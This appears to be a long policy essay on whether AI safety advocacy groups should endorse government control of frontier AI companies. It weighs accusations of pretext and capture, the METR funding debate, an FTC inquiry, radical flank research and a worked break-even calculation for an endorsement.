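Critics accuse AI safety advocates of using safety as a pretext for expanding government power. They also accuse advocates of being captured, meaning that they serve the AI companies or the government instead of the public. A call for state control would strengthen both accusations. Each is partly true of some groups, so an advocate who dismisses both as smears will sound evasive.

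### Safety as a pretext for government power

Libertarians make the pretext charge most often, as Thierer and Thielman did against Sanders's bills in September 2026. The same month, the free-speech group Foundation for Freedom Online published a broader version, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which argues that people who once tried to police speech on social media now want to oversee AI. Its clearest example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's account without banning it, such as holding back posts for seven days. In 2023 OpenAI put him on a committee for a grants programme about public input into AI's rules.

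This shows that one adviser moved from one field to the other, not that researchers who fear losing control of AI want to censor anybody. But the comparison with censorship would be much easier to make if those researchers asked the government to own the chatbots.

Pentagon officials have almost the opposite complaint. They attack effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September, and that Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. Thierer objects to the government restraining private people, so endorsing state control would confirm his suspicion. It would not satisfy Hegseth, who wants the models without the safety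 limits and objects to private people imposing limits on the government.

The movement is easy for Republicans to attack, because about 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey. But the attacks don't seem to have reassured the public about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

### Why the movement's plans provoke resistance

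Richard Ngo, a friendlier critic who then worked at OpenAI, explained this suspicion two years earlier. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its own power. He didn't accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that no group achieves anything without some power. But he thought safety advocates sought it more than most campaigners do, because they care a great deal about results, believe the rest of the world will act too late, and concentrate on persuading elites. His examples include raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, trying to shape the values of AI systems, and keeping research and model weights from the public.

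Other people can't see an advocate's motives, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo thinks this is a useful habit, because people who want power often find a good argument for having it afterwards. His examples of resistance to apparent power-seeking include conspiratorial press coverage, the rise of a pro-acceleration movement around open-source AI, and some of the hostility to billionaire philanthropy. He also expected the struggles over AI to get harder as more people realised that control over it was worth having, because some of them would be extremely good at winning power.

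A federal AGI project would combine several items on Ngo's list: influence in government, a say over the values of the most capable models, and secrecy about their weights. Safety researchers would be obvious candidates to run its testing, so advocates would be asking Congress to create an institution where their friends might hold senior jobs. A senator could be wary of that even without thinking the advocates dishonest. If Ngo is right about the competition, the advocates might not keep those jobs for long.

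Ngo recommended informing the public and building institutions that stop power from concentrating. He also wanted advocates to care less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. He later warned that people who think it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well try to control anyone who might spoil the plan. This provokes resistance, which makes them want more control.

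One reviewer accepted the essay's facts but scored it zero, arguing that American politics divides people over almost any prominent issue, however considerately advocates behave, and that advocates need prominence to get laws passed. That is a good reason to doubt that more considerate advocacy would keep AI out of party politics. But a safety group can avoid looking as though it wants power for itself even after the issue becomes partisan.

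Ngo limited his own argument by conceding that avoiding bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself. A group that dropped every proposal someone might call a power grab would also have to drop licensing and mandatory testing.

### The charge of working for AI companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark admitted he was afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks's theory is that frightened lawmakers pass rules that Anthropic can afford to follow and startups can't. California's frontier safety law, which Anthropic supported, doesn't fit this theory well, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In June 2026, while attacking Sanders's ownership plan, Sacks also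 wrote that the AI labs invite nationalization.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), agrees with Sacks about the companies' motives. He said AI firms were trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, which would let them agree to limit development. Safety advocates who want such an agreement can look like the companies' lobbyists.

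Sam Altman has made state control look like something a company might want. In a public Q&A on X in early 2026, around the time of the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, he said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that he wanted a close partnership between governments and the companies, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. An anonymous commenter on the article wrote that Altman was short of money and wanted a bailout. One comment is weak evidence of public opinion, but a safety group that quotes Altman in support of a federal AGI project should expect the same reaction.

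Safety groups' funding is a more serious matter. Much of it may soon come from the AI company employees whom Leicht described, and Anthropic already funds Public First Action. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. A group that depends on money from shareholders may avoid proposals that would make their shares worthless, even if nobody tells it to.

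METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has received the most detailed criticism. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, writes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He says the foundation is the main funder of a network of groups, including METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

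That doesn't follow, even if Bass's figures are right, because a foundation that owns Anthropic shares isn't Anthropic. METR said on its website in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free access to models and computing credits. If Bass's account of the funding is correct, he has found a conflict of interest, because the foundation would have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

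Gyges (2026) makes a better case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which responds to Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "such as METR" the same kind of access as employees. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

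Gyges praises METR for being candid about its conflict of interest, but METR still has that conflict. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, the company can't veto METR's reports and can require only narrow redactions. This answers part of the criticism, though Anthropic still chose its own inspector.

### The charge of working for the government

Advocates can also look captured by the government if they take its jobs, contracts or access. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder that relied mainly on Moskovitz's money, was paying for fellows in congressional offices and agencies that dealt with AI. The following year the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, whose research group gave rise to METR, to head safety at its new AI institute. A libertarian may see both as signs that a movement is taking over part of the government. A civil-liberties lawyer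 may worry that people who want such jobs will stop criticising the agencies that offer them.

Some versions of the charge rest on very weak evidence. Foundation for Freedom Online points out that METR collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. That indirect link to the government doesn't show whether an official can influence METR's findings.

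State control would make the charge of capture more plausible. If a federal AGI project had the only frontier models, safety researchers would need the government's permission to study them, and the project might be the largest employer in their field. A group that criticised the project could lose access to the models, and its members could lose their best chance of a job.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

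In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and profit-seekers can support the same rule for different reasons. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to coordinate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could quietly reward them for it.

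The investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in 2023, with safety advocates as the Baptists and AI companies that want protection from competition as the bootleggers. His own firm has since helped pay for the campaign against AI regulation, so he isn't a neutral observer. But the model works quite well for nationalization with compensation:

1. Safety advocates argue that frontier AI is too dangerous for private companies and that the government should take it over. They expect no money from this.
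2. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes, normally at market value. Suppose it pays $850 billion for a company, which is roughly what OpenAI was worth in March 2026, while the owners privately think the company is worth only $300 billion. The owners gain $550 billion.
3. The owners now have a reason to support the takeover. They can leave the public argument to the safety advocates, who sound much better making it.
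4. Congress writes a bill. The advocates concentrate on the safety rules, while the owners' lawyers work on the price, the company's debts and who is liable for past accidents.
5. Officials announce that AI is in safe hands. If the safety rules turn out to be weak, the owners keep the money anyway.

If the owners think their company is worth $2 trillion, the takeover would leave them worse off and they would fight it. The model predicts that owners of confident companies will oppose nationalization, while owners of struggling ones may welcome it. It also fits the 5% public stake that Altman has promoted, which would cost the owners little and give the government a reason to protect them.

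Yandle's model explains who supports a rule, not whether the rule is good. The Baptists might have been right to oppose alcohol sales, even though bootleggers profited from the bans. The model suggests that safety advocates should pay attention to which companies would profit from a rule, especially if some of the advocates' donors own shares in them.

### How readers heard a call for confiscation

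People easily connect nationalization with paying the owners, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman found. On 30 October 2026 the news site Zeteo published his column calling for a government takeover of the AI companies. Zeteo also posted a short version on Instagram, where commenters attacked him for wanting a bailout. A friend who knows the AI industry well had read the short version before publication and also thought he wanted a bailout.

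Three days later, Ackerman (2026) answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He blamed himself for leaving this out of the headline. A reader had told him that France paid large sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s, which he hadn't known. The French government had planned to pay less, but it had to offer shareholders more after the Constitutional Council rejected its formula in January 1982.

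The commenters had misread Ackerman, but they understood fairly well how nationalization usually works. He wants to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies, and American courts would almost certainly require compensation. So a supporter of state control who promises confiscation without compensation probably can't deliver it, and if she accepts compensation, she has to explain why people who built something she calls a weapon should receive hundreds of billions of dollars for it.

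Ackerman is a left-wing critic of the AI companies, and he was writing for people who mostly share his views. Readers would be much less generous to a safety group with donors at Anthropic. Instagram comments don't show how common the reaction was, but a group could easily test its own wording on a few hundred voters before publishing it.

Ackerman shows that the capture charge comes from the left as well as from Sacks. He notes that many people suspect AI researchers of predicting extinction to make their companies look powerful before they sell shares to the public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, felt he had to say that such predictions weren't a marketing stunt.

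### What the FTC confirmed about METR

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry had begun that summer. The agency's spokesperson declined to name any other companies to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*).

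A senior FTC official, whom reporters didn't identify, said the agency planned to demand information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers, and included METR among them, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, went further and described METR as a subject of the investigation, but a plan to demand information doesn't establish that. METR had examined security incidents for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the FTC could want its evidence without suspecting it of anything.

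The FTC sent its first demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. A person familiar with the inquiry said that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC said it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from unnamed individuals at other AI companies (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By then it had not publicly confirmed sending METR anything or accused METR of breaking the law.

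METR became politically exposed without asking for state control. Criticism from Bass, Gyges, the Washington Examiner and Foundation for Freedom Online appeared between 14 and 21 September, after Amodei recommended METR by name. The criticism can't have caused the inquiry, which was already under way, but it may have made METR more tempting to mention to reporters.

Such an inquiry can hurt even an innocent organisation, because answering 50 pages of questions takes lawyers and months of staff time. Ferguson's agency had already sent a demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. A federal judge temporarily blocked the demand in August 2025 as probable retaliation for the group's speech. If a safety group wants this administration to have more power over AI and succeeds, that power would go to officials who may also investigate the group.

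### Telling a fair charge from a smear

A fair charge of capture identifies a payment, a power or a decision that someone can check. Gyges, for example, asks who can end METR's access to Anthropic. The Foundation for Freedom Online instead complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests models honestly.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
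|---|---|---|
| Safety is a pretext for government power | The group demands ownership when testing would deal with the danger it describes | It asks for limited powers that expire, and objects when officials abuse them |
| The group serves AI companies | It hides donations, or changes its position to suit a donor | It supports measures that would cost its donors money |
| The group serves the government | An agency can stop it from publishing, or its leaders are seeking jobs there | It criticises agencies that pay it or give it access |

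Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, criticised Anthropic's draft bill in October. This is some evidence against Bass's theory, because an outlet working for Anthropic would be unlikely to do that. But one critical article doesn't clear every group that shares the same funders.

Advocates can show their independence more convincingly by supporting measures that the companies oppose than by declaring it. A group with donors at Anthropic could back the SAFE AI Act's liability rule for developers. It could also oppose government bailouts, as the signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration do.

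Disclosing funding works best before a critic finds it. A group should publish its large donors, how much of its budget each provides, and whether those donors own shares in AI companies. If it then supports nationalization with compensation, it should say which donors would be paid. Sometimes disclosure isn't enough. During the fight over SB 1047, critics noticed that Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation backed the bill, had helped found an AI testing company that might have profited from the bill's audits, and he gave up his shares.

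Taking advice from both parties helps with the pretext charge. A group could ask a former official from each party to criticise a proposal before it comes out, and publish any objections it rejects. A Republican reviewer would probably notice wording that sounds like a takeover sooner than a mostly left-leaning staff would.

The group's leaders could also promise not to take jobs in any agency they ask Congress to create, perhaps for two years. This would answer Ngo's worry directly. Including technical staff would deprive the agency of some of the few people who know how to test frontier models, so the promise should probably cover only the leaders.

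## Weighing the costs and choosing what to say

An advocacy group considering whether to back state control has to weigh several likely losses against a gain that may never come. Most of its estimates of these are guesses, but writing them down helps colleagues who disagree about an endorsement find out which guess they disagree about.

The group could work through six steps:

1. Name the form of control. Nobody can predict how allies would react to "public control of AI", but the allies could say what they think of a rule that lets officials block a release.
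2. List the allies it would affect, and write down what each one supplies, such as votes, testimony, members or money.
3. Estimate how each one's help would change. An ally might quit, stop signing joint letters, or only grumble. The cheapest way to find out is to ask in private. Possible new allies belong on the list too.
4. Estimate what the endorsement would achieve. This is not the same as what state control would achieve, and for a small group it could be close to nothing.
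5. Compare the loss with the gain.
6. Choose the wording and the speaker, even if the decision is not to endorse.

### Which allies matter most

The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz has evidence that helps with the third step. He looked at which interest groups publicly supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, and which of those bills committees took up. As he explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, committee chairs favoured bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign donations made no measurable difference. Lorenz thinks chairs treat a varied coalition as a sign that a bill could survive the later stages.

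Variety mattered more when the parties shared control of the government, as they will from January 2027. Lorenz's data include one earlier period, 2007 and 2008, of a Democratic Congress under a Republican president.

If Lorenz is right that varied coalitions help bills advance, losing the only free-market group behind a testing bill would hurt more than losing one of five safety groups. Socialists who want public ownership would be a poor replacement, because the alliance already has progressives and unions. But Lorenz found a correlation, and varied groups may have joined bills that already looked likely to advance. Getting through committee is also only a start, as the 11 AI bills of summer 2026 showed.

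### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A group thinks there is a 10% chance that the government will take over the leading AI companies in the next few years. If that happens, it sees a 20% chance that the takeover will come with safety terms, such as an inspector who can stop a training run. It thinks its endorsement would raise that chance to 25%, because the sponsors would consult it on the text. But the endorsement would annoy enough Republicans to lower the chance of a separate law on mandatory testing from 30% to 26%.

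The extra 5 points matter only if the takeover happens, which has a 10% chance, so the expected gain is 0.5 percentage points, against a loss of 4 points. Backing the takeover is therefore worthwhile only if adding safety terms to it is worth more than eight times as much as passing the testing law. That is a question about safety, not politics, so the group has to judge it for itself.

The general formula is:

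break-even ratio = fall in the chance of a testing law ÷ (chance of a takeover × rise in the chance of safety terms)

The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 8 |
| The chance of a takeover is 2% | 40 |
| The chance of a takeover is 50% | 1.6 |
| The endorsement adds 1 point to the chance of safety terms | 40 |
| The endorsement adds 10 points to the chance of safety terms | 4 |
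| The endorsement costs the testing law 1 point | 2 |
| The endorsement costs the testing law 8 points | 16 |

Doubling any of these estimates doubles or halves the ratio, so the least certain estimate matters most. That is probably the chance of a government takeover. Aschenbrenner expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, but according to a 2026 article in The Cairo Review, formal nationalization was not close. Two people who put the chance at 50% and 2% would get ratios 25 times apart, even if they agreed on every other estimate.

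This also makes the method easy to abuse. Someone who already wants to endorse can justify doing so by raising that one number, so the group should agree on the number before anyone calculates the result, ideally with a forecaster from outside the movement.

The example assumes that the endorsement has no effect on whether the takeover happens. If the endorsement instead raises the chance of a takeover from 10% to 11%, the chance of a takeover with safety terms goes from 2% to 2.75%, but the chance of one without them also rises, from 8% to 8.25%. A group that fears an unsafe government project more than it fears private companies might then have made things worse.

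The example also counts only one lost law, but an ally who stops trusting the group may refuse to help with the next five. On the other hand, a testing law might be pointless after a takeover, in which case losing it matters only if no takeover happens. A 50% chance of takeover would then halve the loss to 2 points and lower the ratio to 0.8, so backing would be worthwhile even if the group valued the testing law slightly more.

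While a takeover looks unlikely, a group has a good reason to wait before endorsing one. It can still endorse next year, but it can't easily take back an endorsement that its opponents have quoted.

### Five possible stances

The table lists the political costs and possible gains of five things a group could say. It does not cover whether state control would make AI safer. The entries are judgements based on how each audience has behaved so far.

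| Stance | Political cost | Possible political gain |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | High, especially among free-market writers, civil-liberties groups and Republicans | Support from people on the left who want public ownership, and some hawks |
| Endorse with conditions | Nearly as high, because opponents can quote the endorsement and leave out the conditions | A better claim to help write the terms |
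| Stay silent | Low, until a reporter or senator asks | Time to see whether a takeover becomes likely |
| Oppose | Some on the left, and suspicion that the group is protecting its donors' shares | Goodwill from libertarians and civil-liberties groups |
| Say what would change one's mind | Low to moderate, because critics may call it an endorsement with a delay | Room to change position later without seeming dishonest |

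Attaching conditions to an endorsement protects a group less than its staff would expect, as the bailout complaints against Ackerman showed. The group should put its most important condition in the same sentence as the endorsement, so that nobody can quote one without the other.

Opposing state control would please several groups at once, but that position is hard to reverse. If officials took over a company anyway, a group that had spent a year arguing against state control would have little standing to ask for safety terms.

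Saying what would change a group's mind works only if the conditions are events anyone can check. A group might write, "We don't support government ownership of AI companies. We would reconsider if a company defied a court order to withdraw a dangerous model." A vaguer condition, such as "if the risks become too great", would leave it unclear when the group would reconsider, and opponents would suspect that it had already decided to support government ownership.

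A group can also discuss state control without taking a side, as Cheng and Katzke did in *Soft Nationalization*. They described their work as a model of how the US government was likely to behave, meant to make safety agendas more effective. A forecast like theirs helps a group decide in advance what safety terms to seek. It is less useful to a group whose members have already called for nationalization, because readers will assume the group is predicting what it wants to happen.

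### Who should say it

If somebody is going to call for state control, it would harm the movement less coming from an individual or a new organisation than from an established group negotiating a testing bill. Leicht makes a related argument about donors' money. He thinks opponents can easily raise money and run adverts against a small, tightly knit cluster of safety groups, and he would rather safety groups disagree openly in Congress than present a strong consensus on beliefs they hold weakly. A separate group that backed nationalization would fit that plan, and the others could disagree with it in public.

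Critics sometimes treat separate organisations as a single movement, though. *The past and future of AI safety*, a From the New World piece partly about California's SB 1047, claims that "doomers", mostly drawn from and funded by effective altruism, led almost all the groups then working on AI policy. It lists three separate organisations as examples. Critics would probably also lump in a new group that shared donors, an office or board members with the old ones. They would be less likely to do so with a retired official or an academic who had no ties to those groups.

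### Arguments that the cost is overstated

Backing state control may no longer be unusual enough to do AI safety advocates much political harm. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* that Altman asked to meet Sanders in June, just after Sanders proposed taking half of the AI companies' stock. Altman told Sanders he couldn't support 50% but wanted to work with him on the general idea. The Trump administration had also considered taking over Spirit Airlines earlier in the year, before it closed.

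So a senator who hears a safety group mention public ownership is unlikely to be shocked. But Altman and Trump were talking about sharing the profits from AI, which threatens the companies much less than control over what they build. Safety groups also lack Trump's loyal voters, who may follow him to a new position.

A group that stays silent could also lose influence over an idea that later becomes popular. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she started organising PauseAI US, safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible. About three years later, she sees it moving quickly through the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians treat as reasonable. In September, 17 senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, which gives her view some support. It is hard to say how much campaigners contributed, because AI agents had been breaking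 into other companies' systems over the summer, which would have made a pause more popular anyway.

Others argue that moderation gains advocates very little. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites the defeat of SB 1047, which it considers fairly light regulation. That defeat is a fair warning that modest proposals can still be attacked. But California passed a narrower frontier safety law the following year, so moderation did eventually gain something.

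People with experience of Washington disagree about this. In the 2024 discussion *tlevin's shortform*, tlevin argued that effective groups there usually win small changes that are hard to reverse, then build on them. He thought a radical proposal could make its supporters' allies look unreasonable to policymakers, who have little time and rely on signs of credibility. He regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters", an idea associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, sometimes as a reason not to listen to people worried about AI.

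One commenter replied that Congress now passes few bills and that those tend to be large, which favours big requests. Another had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None complained about radical ideas, though some disliked visitors who didn't understand why a proposal was stuck. Their answers are useful evidence about how to behave in meetings, but they probably understate how much radical ideas put policymakers off, since a staffer who finds a group too radical may never agree to meet it.

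### Do radical demands help moderate groups?

Some campaigners hope that a radical demand will make a moderate one look reasonable by comparison. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. If the effect occurred here, calls for nationalization would help a testing law, and the 4-point loss in the worked example would become a gain.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They wrote four versions of a description of an activist group, varying its agenda and tactics separately. Each participant read one version, then read the same description of a moderate group in the same movement and said how much they supported the moderate group.

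The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants. The radical agenda was to end all human consumption of animals, while the moderate one was to improve factory farms and encourage people to eat less meat. The radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks with blood and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins.

The climate experiment had 1,656 participants. Its radical agenda was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and its moderate one was to phase fossil fuels out of cars and heating over 15 years. Activists with radical tactics damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

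Radical tactics by one group raised support for a moderate group, from 5.01 to 5.25 out of 7 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. A radical agenda had no significant effect on that support in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements.

People who call for nationalization have a radical agenda, but they mostly pursue it by writing columns and introducing bills. The closest comparison is therefore between the two versions of the climate experiment in which activists stayed peaceful. Support for the moderate group was 68.4 when the other group had a moderate agenda and 70.2 when it had a radical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that demanding a takeover would help a testing law.

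A safety group that demands the government take shares from AI companies should expect to lose support. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda lowered support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7, about twice the drop from radical tactics. Ending meat-eating is probably less popular than taking shares from AI companies, so a safety group might lose less support.

The experiments are also somewhat reassuring for groups that stay moderate, because another group's radical agenda didn't significantly reduce their support. But participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and nobody tried to convince them that the groups were really the same. Simpson and colleagues expect that opponents who linked the two could shrink the benefit or even reverse it. Free-market critics have already done something similar with Sanders's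 two AI bills. The participants were also members of the public, who may react differently from a senator's staff.

Later evidence is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about protests. The presence of radicals raised support for the moderates among 485 people who read about a British university's catering, but instead lowered support for the radicals among 455 who read about fracking in the United States. The articles varied how activists protested, so they too provide little evidence about the effect of asking for more.

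Opponents can also make a moderate demand look extreme by introducing a new middle position, a tactic described in *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*. For example, an AI company could offer voluntary audits so that mandatory testing seems radical. The post doesn't test the idea, but it is plausible, and the tactic would work whether or not anyone had called for nationalization.

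### Is state control a second cause?

The July 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* gives the strongest warning against adding to the movement's demands. It describes an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth but posts constantly about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder how worried she really was about the asteroid.

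The essay divides political positions into "load-bearing" ones, which a movement needs to achieve its purpose, and "hobby" ones, which it doesn't. Rules on computing power, licensing and treaties are load-bearing for AI safety. Opinions on housing or immigration are hobbies, and voicing any of them reduces the credibility that the whole movement shares.

The essay doesn't say whether state control is part of a safety group's mission or a separate cause. A group can test a policy by asking whether it would still want the policy if it had no effect on the risk of catastrophe. The group would then have no reason to want a power to stop training runs, so that power is part of the mission. It might still want AI companies to pay dividends to every American, so the dividends are a separate cause. Sanders's June bill includes both dividends and board seats that could block decisions, and a safety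 group could support the power to block without commenting on the dividends.

Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2022) help to explain why taking up a second cause might hurt a group. Their draft book chapter, *Issue Partisanship and Incentives to Polarize*, examines the public positions that 4,893 interest groups took on bills between 1973 and 2018. They argue that a group can show loyalty to a party by taking positions outside its main issue, as when a hypothetical gun owners' organisation comes out against abortion. Legislators in the other party then see less reason to meet the group, and its show of loyalty is believable because it has given something up.

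The chapter measures which positions groups take but not how many meetings they lose afterwards, so the size of the cost is still unknown. Grossmann adds in *Counterproductive interest group polarization* that building a coalition inside one party has historically not been the most effective way to change policy.

Backing state control can be part of the AI safety mission and still lose advocates allies and make the issue partisan. The essay argues that climate politics became partisan partly because activists took up every other cause. But it also cites two factors that staying on topic couldn't have prevented: climate policy threatened rich industries, and it resembled what the left already wanted. Both would be true of a government takeover of OpenAI, even if advocates carefully avoided unrelated issues such as housing.

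Critics may not separate the safety case for state control from other arguments for it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing together as reasons people give for central control. An advocate who supports state control only for safety reasons would have to say so every time.

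Some people think safety advocates need to take up more causes. One commenter on the essay argued that avoiding the left had led people who cared about safety to join AI companies when they should have opposed them. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* describes some form of nationalization as appealing and says the safety movement underrates the organised left as a partner. Transformer's article on the movement suggests that current economic worries may be what gets politicians to consider extreme risks at all.

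The case for backing state control is good if the movement mainly needs more people. It is weaker for a group that needs Republican votes in the Senate, where new allies on the left can't make up for a lost Republican vote. A sensible compromise is to follow the essay's rule of cultivating champions on both the left and the right. A safety group could decline to endorse any form of state control until it has a sponsor in each party.

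### Early signs of trouble

Damage from an endorsement may take months to become obvious, so the group should write down how things stand before it publishes. It can then watch for four problems:

- **Co-sponsors from one party only.** Two of the three frontier AI bills in Congress in early December had no Republican backer even without a prominent safety group endorsing state control, so this proves little by itself. A Republican who had agreed to sponsor a bill and then withdraws is a much clearer sign.
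- **Allies leaving joint letters.** Few organisations announce that they have fallen out with a partner. They are more likely to miss a deadline or say that their lawyers need more time. One absence means nothing, but after the second the group should call and ask.
- **Opponents quoting the endorsement against unrelated bills.** A senator might read it aloud at a hearing on whistleblower protection, for example. This is the most serious sign, because it means that groups which never endorsed state control are paying for it too.
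- **One group's view attributed to everyone.** A headline may say that "AI safety groups" want nationalization when only one does. The others should ask for a correction the same day, since later articles will copy the mistake.

The group should also decide beforehand how it would respond to each problem. If a Republican sponsor withdraws, for instance, the group could hand the testing bill to an ally that never endorsed state control and stop appearing at events for the bill. If opponents start using the endorsement against other people's bills, the allies could publish a short statement that lists who supports state control and who doesn't. They will find the statement easier to agree on before the endorsement comes out, while they are still on good terms.
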